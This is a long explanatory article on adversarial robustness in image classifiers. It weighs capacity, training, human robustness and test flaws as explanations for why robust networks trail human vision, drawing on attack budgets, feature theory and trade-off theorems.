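# Do capacity limits explain why robust neural networks fall short of human vision?

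## What is the gap between robust models and people, and what could explain it?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, are set by training on labelled examples. They classify ordinary photographs very accurately. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which networks match or exceed human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

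The same networks fail in a way that people do not seem to. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an optimisation procedure has picked to make a classifier err. A photograph of a horse altered in this way may look unchanged to a viewer while the network labels it as another animal. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to such attacks, includes results for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard correctly labels 94.78% of the unmodified test pictures and 0.0% of the attacked ones.

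Researchers have since found training methods that greatly improve accuracy on adversarial images, but it remains below accuracy on unaltered images, which these methods usually reduce. One proposed explanation is limited capacity. Networks of the current design may be unable to represent the features that people use, or may have to be too large for anyone to train. Comparing this explanation with others requires defining some terms.

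### Attacks, budgets and adversarial training

To define a "small" change, researchers choose a norm, which is a rule for measuring a change's size, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they allow. Under the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture to change at once, each rising or falling independently by up to 8.

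The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changed every value by the full 8/255 allowed under the ℓ∞ budget would have an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an ℓ2 attacker may change a single value by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Each budget allows perturbations that the other excludes, so a model's score under one does not determine its score under the other.

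The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbed inputs that the procedure recomputes against the current model at each step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it in the standard form, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

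Here x is an image, y is its label, and 𝒟 is the distribution they are drawn from. The network f has parameters θ, δ is the perturbation, and L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss that an attacker can cause on one image within the budget. The outer minimum is the search for parameters that make this loss as low as possible on average.

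For a network of useful size the inner maximum is out of reach as an exact calculation, so the procedure approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step looks like this:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign. It moves every value by a step α in that direction, then projects the result back into the allowed set 𝒮, which trims any change that is too large. Bartoldson and colleagues use a step of α = 2/255 and a limit of ε = 8/255. If a pixel value starts with a random offset of +5/255 and its gradient stays positive, the first step moves the offset to +7/255. The second moves it to +9/255, and the projection cuts it back to +8/255.

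Bartoldson and colleagues run ten such steps on every batch of training images, and estimate that each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this added computation as the reason the method is hard to scale up. Bartoldson and colleagues also depart slightly from the formula by using a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on clean images against performance on perturbed ones.

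A trained model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within the budget. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, since a better attack can only lower it.

The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: an untargeted version of PGD that sets its own step size, a targeted version with a different loss, a targeted attack called FAB that looks for the nearest point where the answer changes, and Square, which tries random square patches without using gradients. An image counts as a success only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Testing with one attack is not enough. In the same paper, a face classifier with a privacy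 defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square alone but 0.9% under either version of PGD, and its overall score was zero.

Even AutoAttack's full set of attacks can overestimate a model's robustness, so RobustBench also gives a "best known" figure next to the AutoAttack one. For MeanSparse, a method that adds a filtering operation to a finished network, an attack adapted to that operation lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 75.28% to 73.10%. Another defence's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

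### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Why an accurate network should be so easy to fool is a separate matter from how to fool it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an answer in terms of features. In their framework a feature is any function f from images to real numbers, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

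$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, or for short a robust feature, if some correlation γ > 0 remains after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature passes the first test, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on clean data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label within the budget.

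A feature can predict the label well without being robust, as a small example shows. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and an attacker can shift each number by up to 0.1. Suppose also that x₁ equals the label nine times in ten and its opposite otherwise. The feature f₁ = x₁ then has a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the label. The worst perturbation reduces this to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so f₁ is robust. Now suppose x₂ always equals 0.05 times the label. Rescaled to unit variance, the feature is f₂ = 20·x₂, and its correlation with the label is 1. But a shift of 0.1 in x₂ shifts f₂ by 2, so the worst-case correlation is 1 − 2 = −1, which means f₂ always predicts the wrong label.

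A classifier that follows f₂ has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while one that follows f₁ has 90% of each. No weighted sum of the two features achieves both 100% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy, because f₂ must outweigh f₁ to correct the 10% of cases where f₁ is wrong, and the attacker then controls every answer. Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict, so it favours f₂. The adversarial loss penalises reliance on f₂ and pushes the classifier towards f₁.

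Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the budget ε. If ε were 0.02 instead of 0.1, f₂ would keep a worst-case correlation of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and would count as robust. "Robust" therefore means robust to a stated set of changes, which may not match what people can or cannot see.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions are broader than the intuition behind them, since a feature can count as useful and non-robust merely because it adds a useless, non-robust part to a useful, robust one. They also do not claim that every adversarial perturbation reverses a useful feature. An attacker can also exploit a network's strong reaction to a pattern that predicts nothing, which can arise, for instance, from overfitting to a limited training set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) repeat this concession in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to comments on the paper, and call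 such cases "bugs". The distinction matters for the comparison with people because removing a bug does not reduce accuracy on unperturbed images, while giving up a useful feature may.

People seem to classify photographs both robustly and accurately, which suggests that photographs differ from the two-number example, where no classifier can be both robust and fully accurate. If photographs were like that example, the lower accuracy of robust models would need no further explanation.

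### How large the gap is

The top entry for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard, under ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 87.14% and 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so robust accuracy rose by almost thirty percentage points in six years. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard and found none newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or people may only have stopped submitting models. Either way, the leaderboard includes only results that others have checked, so its top score is not an upper limit on robust accuracy.

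On ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is half as large, ε = 4/255. Reznik and colleagues report 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, on a random sample of 1,000 images. Bunzel reports 78.80% and 62.12% for the leaderboard's top entry, a Swin-L with MeanSparse added. The sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 percentage points, too large to tell the two models apart.

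| Test set | Attack budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
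| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, adversarial training | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

The attack lowers the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model by 20 points and that of the ImageNet model by 17. On CIFAR-100, the drop is nearly 33 points, although the image size and attack budget are the same as for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten, and there seem to be fewer robust ways to tell classes apart when the differences between them are finer.

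Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but most of that loss isn't visible in the table because it includes only one ordinary network. Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinarily trained model of the same architecture. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average, ranging from 20.5 points below to 0.4 above. His baselines use the original training recipes for those architectures, not the improved ones that came later, so the true loss is probably larger. The ten most robust models average 13 points below the best ordinary ImageNet classifier of any architecture, which reaches 91.0%.

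Robust models misclassify clean images that other networks get right, and perturbations that people hardly notice still make them misclassify a sixth to a third of the test set. An explanation of the gap should account for both shortfalls.

### From the gap to four explanations

The case for a capacity limit starts from an argument that seems almost too simple:

1. People classify these images accurately, and small perturbations hardly affect them.
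2. A person looking at a picture computes some function from images to labels. A function that is both accurate and robust therefore exists.
3. The networks that researchers have trained do not compute such a function.
4. So either the networks cannot express it, or training misses it, or people are not in fact robust, or the test is faulty.

The second step is sound, but it shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists in a system with as many connections as a brain and a lifetime of visual experience. It does not show how many parameters or how much data an artificial network would need, or that gradient-based training could learn the same function.

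More depends on the first step, and the evidence for it is unusual because people and networks are not tested in the same way. An attacker who tests a network can use its gradients to tailor each perturbation to it. Nobody can compute gradients through a person, so people are shown pictures that were tailored to a network's weaknesses. In a small-scale estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues, people classify about 90% of such pictures from CIFAR-10 correctly, but that score is not a robust accuracy in the sense used in the table.

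According to the capacity explanation, people are robust and the test is fair, but current networks fall short because of their representational capacity, the set of functions they can compute. If this is right, better training methods will help only up to a point, and further progress will require other architectures or larger models.

If the training explanation is right, suitable parameter settings exist for the networks on the leaderboard, but the training procedure doesn't find them. There may be too little data, or the optimisation may get stuck. The inductive bias may also be wrong, meaning that the architecture and training method favour other functions that fit the training images equally well. A larger network could then help by making a good solution easier to find, even though the smaller one could already express it. This possibility makes results on model size hard to interpret.

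Another possibility is that people are not robust. Human vision may also rely on features that an attacker could reverse, and may seem robust only because nobody has been able to attack it directly. If so, the function in step 2 may not exist, and the networks' failure to match it needs no special explanation.

Finally, the gap may come partly from a flaw in the test. The pixel budget limits how many steps each pixel can change, regardless of what the picture shows. On a 32-by-32 picture, changing every pixel by 8 steps can turn a blurry horse into a plausible dog. An image that no longer shows its labelled class to a human viewer is called invalid. The benchmark still accepts only "horse", so it would mark a network wrong for answering "dog" as people do.

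When a viewer's answer differs from an image's original label, either the viewer or the label could be wrong, depending on what the label is meant to record. If it records what was photographed, such as a horse, the viewer has made a mistake. If it records what people see in the picture as it now appears, the viewer is right and the label is out of date. Benchmarks rarely specify which meaning applies, because the two almost always agree for clean images.

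More than one of the four explanations could be true. The best CIFAR-10 model fails on about 26% of attacked images. If roughly 10% of attacked images are invalid, as Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, a faulty test could account for about 10 of those 26 percentage points. A capacity limit might explain most of the remaining 16 points or none of them.

### Three meanings of "capacity limit"

Discussions of capacity often conflate three claims. The strongest is that no network of a given kind can express the robust features, however large it is. A weaker claim is that such networks can express them, but only at an impractical size. The weakest is that a network of ordinary size can express the features but does not learn them. Only the first two concern representational capacity. The third is the training explanation, but writers who say that an architecture "can't" acquire some feature often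 mean only this.

The two-number example can illustrate all three if the network has to work out the robust feature f₁ from pixels instead of receiving it as a number. Suppose f₁ depends on whether two distant parts of an object match, both striped or both plain. An architecture that scores each small patch of the image separately and adds up the scores cannot compute f₁, however many units it has per patch. The scores for "both striped" and "both plain" always add up to the same total as the scores for the two mixed cases, so the network cannot give both matching pairs positive scores and both mismatched pairs negative scores. This is a limit of the strongest kind. General-purpose networks are not restricted in this way, since wide enough ones can approximate any continuous function, so anyone who makes the strongest claim about them has to say what the restriction is.

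Now suppose that the architecture can compare distant parts, but the number of units it needs doubles with each part added to the comparison. It needs about a thousand units to compare ten parts and about a trillion to compare forty, so a network that can express the function exists in principle but is too large to build in practice. Evidence for this kind of limit has to show how the required size grows with the number of pixels, the number of classes or the budget, and a single failed network can't show that.

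Or suppose that a thousand units are enough for f₁ and the network has a million. Training can still fail to find f₁. Neither part of the object predicts the label on its own, so early in training a small change towards detecting either part doesn't reduce the loss, and the parameters move towards whatever does. Different data, a different loss or a different starting point might then fix the problem without changing the architecture.

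The idea that architecture determines which features a network learns goes back to the 2019 debate over adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues, guarding against the reading that these examples come purely from the dataset, suggested that the features responsible might be "only learnable by certain architectures". They meant non-robust features, whereas the capacity explanation applies the idea to the robust features that people presumably use. "Learnable" also fits any of the three claims, since a network can fail to learn a feature because it cannot express it or because training does not lead to it. In the same reply, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that standard architectures become noticeably more robust when only the training images change. Those networks could therefore already express a partly robust classifier, but ordinary training on ordinary images had not produced one.

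## Can any classifier be both robust and accurate on natural images?

A capacity limit can explain the gap only if a better classifier is possible. People are the usual proof that one is, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, it may be impossible for a classifier to be as robust as a person and as accurate as the best ordinary network, even if one could match a person on both.

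### A task where robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier of any kind can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

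The first number is a strong feature, which equals the label 19 times in 20 when p = 0.95. The other d numbers are weak features, each drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a centre shifted towards the label by a small amount, η.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of these features is also centred at 0.03 times the label, but its standard deviation is only 0.01 because independent noise mostly cancels out. Its sign therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time, and a classifier that uses the average easily beats one that uses x₁.

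An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 (an ℓ∞ constraint) can make that classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. Subtracting 0.06·y from every weak feature moves its mean from +0.03·y to −0.03·y, where it would be for the opposite label. A change of the same size hardly affects x₁, whose value is +1 or −1.

A classifier might combine the strong and weak features in some clever way, so the proof has to cover every possible combination. Let α be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where x₁ matches the label, and β its error rate on clean inputs where x₁ is misleading, both averaged over the two labels. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

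$$p\,\alpha+(1-p)\,\beta\ \le\ \delta$$

Now take an input with label +1 where x₁ is correct. After the attack, it has x₁ = +1 and weak features that look as if the label were −1. Clean inputs with label −1 and a misleading x₁ look exactly the same. The classifier's mistakes on those clean inputs consist of answering +1, which happens at rate β. It must answer +1 at the same rate on the attacked inputs, where +1 is correct. If x₁ was misleading to begin with, the attacked input looks like a clean input of the other class with every feature in agreement, and the classifier is right only at rate α. Since other attacks may do even better, this gives an upper bound:

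$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ p\,\beta+(1-p)\,\alpha\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\big[p\,\alpha+(1-p)\,\beta\big]\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The middle inequality holds because p is at least one half.

With p = 0.95 and clean accuracy of at least 99%, the bound on robust accuracy is (0.95/0.05) × 1% = 19%. Counting cases gives the same number. x₁ is misleading in 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 1% error can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It must therefore follow the weak features rather than x₁ in at least four fifths of them. The attacker makes the weak features disagree with x₁ in the 95% of inputs where x₁ is correct, and the classifier then answers correctly at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the bound rises to 76%. At 95% it reaches 95%, and a classifier that uses only x₁ achieves 95% accuracy both with and without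 the attack.

This derivation doesn't depend on the number of training examples or parameters. α and β can be the error rates of any classifier, including one chosen with complete knowledge of the data distribution, and the attacker doesn't need to know which classifier is in use. More data would only help a learner approach the classifier that is most accurate on clean inputs, and in this task that classifier is not robust. A larger network could express more functions, but none of them could separate attacked inputs of one class from clean inputs of the other.

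Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, but the benefit shrank and then reversed as the number grew. This would be expected if the data distribution, rather than a shortage of examples, caused the loss of accuracy, but the training method could also be the cause.

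The artificial task doesn't reproduce the gap between clean and robust accuracy that adversarially trained models show on photographs. Adversarial training on the task produces a classifier whose clean and robust accuracy both equal p, or 95% in the example. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 79.57% clean accuracy but only 41.93% robust accuracy. This kind of trade-off could explain why robust models lose clean accuracy, but not why their robust accuracy is so much lower still.

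### How far apart the classes are

In the artificial task, the classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether image classes are close enough for this to happen. They define a distribution as r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Using the ℓ∞ norm, they searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels:

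| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images excludes three of the 73,257 images, including one picture that appears twice with different labels. Yang and colleagues also excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

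In CIFAR-10, the minimum distance between training images of different classes is 0.212, so any two such images differ by at least 54 of 255 steps in some pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 steps therefore cannot produce an image that is reachable from training images of two different classes.

Yang and colleagues then show how to build a robust classifier from separated classes. Let 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all possible inputs in class i. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the lowest score:

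$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),\qquad g(x)=\arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

The score for each class is the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. An unmodified horse picture is at distance 0 from the horse class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the horse class remains closest. The classifier is therefore 100% accurate and 100% robust to perturbations smaller than r. Its scores are also locally Lipschitz, which means that near the data they change by at most 1/r times the change in the input.

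This proof assumes access to every possible horse picture. With only a training set, the classifier has to use the distance to the nearest training example instead of the distance to the class, and a new horse picture is no longer at distance 0 from its own class. It might be 0.50 from the nearest training horse and 0.45 from the nearest training deer, so the classifier would be wrong even without an attack. The measurements in the table limit how close the wrong class can be, but they don't measure how close the right one is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier matches the nearest-neighbour rule only with infinite data or known classes.

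They also acknowledge that separation in a sample does not prove separation in the full distribution, but they argue that close pairs must at least be rare because none turned up in the test sets. The task of Tsipras and colleagues shows why this is weak evidence. If someone draws 50,000 examples from it, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03 as before, the noise will almost certainly make any two examples with different labels differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature. A separation of 0.12 would be enough to rule out overlap under the attacker's budget of 0.06, and the sample exceeds that by a factor of more than thirty. The distance-based classifier would be perfect and robust on that sample. Yet on new examples, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

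The test does not detect the problem because ℓ∞ distance measures only the largest difference between two inputs at any one pixel. Any two photographs differ greatly in at least one pixel, whether or not they show the same kind of object. Robustness depends on whether the differences that reveal the class are larger than the allowed perturbation, and the distance between the closest pair does not measure that.

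Yang and colleagues could better answer Tsipras and colleagues by pointing to the conditions of the theorem. The bound applies only if the perturbation budget is at least as large as the gap between the class centres in every weak feature, and the two classes in the artificial task come from bell curves that extend indefinitely and overlap. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy these conditions. The theorem therefore does not establish a trade-off for natural images, although one remains possible because the distances do not rule it out.

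Yang and colleagues also trained a standard WideResNet-40-10 with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. When adversarially trained on the training images alone, the same architecture correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. The network can evidently express a function that is robust around thousands of particular images. But it may have memorised them, so the result doesn't establish how large a network must be to work on new images as well.

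### A robust classifier that exists but cannot be learned

Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, the training data may not contain enough information to identify it. Prach and Lampert (2024) prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* with another artificial task. Each input has d − 1 large coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary lookup table φ assigns a label to every combination of these coordinates. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ, or δ·φ.

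For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and a lookup table that gives the label for each combination. A classifier that uses this table is always right, even after small changes to the large coordinates. A classifier that uses the sign of the last coordinate is also always right on clean data and is trivial to learn, but an attacker can erase that coordinate. A robust learner must therefore learn the table from examples. The training set reveals at most 1.2% of the entries, and the learner can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible tables, the learner's robust accuracy is below 51%.

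A larger network would not help here because the missing entries are not in the data. More examples would eventually help, unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because every new combination fills in another entry. Photographs are much more regular than an arbitrary table (slightly different pictures of a horse are all pictures of a horse), so the theorem does not establish how much data natural images require. It does show that we can't conclude, just because people can do this, that a good learner could do it from 50,000 pictures.

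Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ on inputs with d values between 0 and 1, then the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that size, given at least 37·⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ training examples. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. If the separation that Yang and colleagues measured held for the whole distribution, δ would be 0.106 and the guarantee would require 37 × 10³⁰⁷² training images. Learners that exploit the structure of images surely need far fewer, but class separation alone does not guarantee that fewer would be enough.

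### What networks learn from altered training images

The theoretical results do not establish which features real photographs contain. Ilyas and colleagues investigated this by altering the CIFAR-10 training images and checking what networks could learn from them through ordinary training. They always tested the networks on the original test images.

They first made a "robustified" training set. For each training image x, they recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They then picked another training image at random, changed its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations as x, and gave the result the label of x. They wanted to carry over the features that the robust network uses while leaving every other feature unrelated to the label. As a control, they made a "non-robust" training set in the same way from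 the activations of an ordinary network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a network that resisted nearly half of the weaker attacks, although the training set contained no attacked images. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results with a different architecture from the one used to make the images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no standard component, such as the residual architecture or the usual optimiser, makes a network vulnerable regardless of its training data.

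This is evidence against blaming the architecture for all of the vulnerability, but it is weaker evidence about a capacity limit. The robustified images came from a network of ordinary design, so they can contain only features that network had learned. If people use robust features that no current architecture can express, the robustified images would lack them too. Changing the data recovered only part of the source network's robustness. At the larger perturbation budget, accuracy under attack was 21.85%, against 70.90% for the source network.

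In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave training images labels that would look wrong to any person. They chose a target class for each image, perturbed the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. For example, an image that still looked like a horse might be labeled "ship". They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on clean, correctly labeled images.

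When they chose the targets at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. On Restricted ImageNet it reached 87.9%. Only the tiny perturbations linked the pictures systematically to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real ships, horses and the other classes.

The random version has a loophole, because a perturbation can also slightly shift a robust feature. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is unrelated to the label before the attack, but afterward it is slightly higher on average for images labeled "cat". A network could learn the correct rule from this small difference.

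To close the loophole, Ilyas and colleagues made a version in which each class received the label of the next class in the list, so every horse was labeled "ship" and every ship "truck". The robust features now consistently predicted the wrong class, so a network that learned them would fail on the real test set. Networks trained on this version still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected.

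They repeated the experiment with perturbations computed against an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on the correct labels fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. The network trained on shifted labels gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time, so it had learned what the pictures visibly showed. Useful non-robust patterns therefore seem to come specifically from perturbations against ordinary networks.

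Architecture still affects which of these many usable patterns a network learns from a dataset, and similar architectures tend to learn similar ones. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images, the ones that learned most from those images were also most often fooled by perturbations made for the original ResNet-50.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such patterns directly in the simpler problem of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He considered linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values with weights a. For these, the worst-case correlation with the label has an exact formula:

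$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's correlation on clean images, and the second is how much an attacker can reduce it. ‖a‖∗ measures how much a unit of perturbation can change the weighted sum, and ‖a‖Σ measures how much that sum naturally varies between images. A feature is easy to reverse if images vary little along its direction. When Goh examined the main directions of variation one at a time, the non-robust ones were also poor predictors. But combining many of them produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues relies on the same mechanism, which Goh found in real photographs.

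Even so, useful non-robust features do not imply a trade-off, because an accurate classifier may not need them. In the two-number example, if x₁ always matched the label instead of nine times in ten, a classifier could ignore x₂ and be perfectly accurate and robust. Nothing in ordinary training would discourage it from using x₂, though. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example. Their experiments show that networks can predict labels from non-robust features, but do not show that robust features are insufficient.

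### Objections to the feature account

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that adversarial perturbations need not contain any useful features. He modified the attack so that it pushed one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks confident in the correct class. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against its intended network, compared with 99.6% for PGD. Against a newly trained network, it succeeded only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with these perturbations, the new network got only 2.5% of the original test labels right and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned nothing about the real classes from the perturbations.

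He also constructed a dataset with no fragile directions. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds of image and withstands perturbations of up to 0.9, nearly half the distance between black and white. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which requires the network's output to change sharply around individual images.

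Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist but argue that removing them will not be enough, because other perturbations exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations support the link between usefulness and transfer, since those that failed to fool other networks were also useless for training them.

The reply answers the objection to the original paper's main claim, but Nakkiran's replication also shows how much the result depends on the perturbation. In the original shifted-label experiment, the network learned more from the fragile patterns than from the visible ones, giving the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. When Nakkiran used standard PGD with the ℓ∞ budget, the order reversed, with 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted. Both experiments show that networks can learn from fragile patterns, but the network favored them over robust ones only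 in the original.

Goh objects that the definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers mixtures of a useful, robust part and a useless, fragile one. Engstrom and colleagues argue that such mixtures cannot explain the shifted-label experiment. An attack on a mixture would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network trained on shifted labels would learn to associate it with the wrong label and fail on the test set.

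Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that robust and non-robust features are entangled. The fragile features of ordinary networks, they say, respond to small patterns that usually occur together with larger, robust patterns that people can recognise. For instance, a fragile feature might respond to a patch of fur texture and a robust one to the whole animal. On this view, an attacker succeeds by adding the small pattern without the large one. The shifted-label experiment partly counters this argument, since its networks learned from the small patterns even though the large ones indicated another class. But entanglement would explain why the small patterns predict the class in ordinary photographs. It would also make a trade-off between robustness and accuracy less likely, because a classifier that reliably detected the large patterns would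 lose little by ignoring the small ones.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features only in supervised learning, where networks train on labelled images. Li and colleagues also tested other kinds of learning, including methods that learn from unlabelled images by reconstructing hidden parts or by matching different views of the same image. Non-robust features transferred poorly to these methods, while robust features transferred well. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

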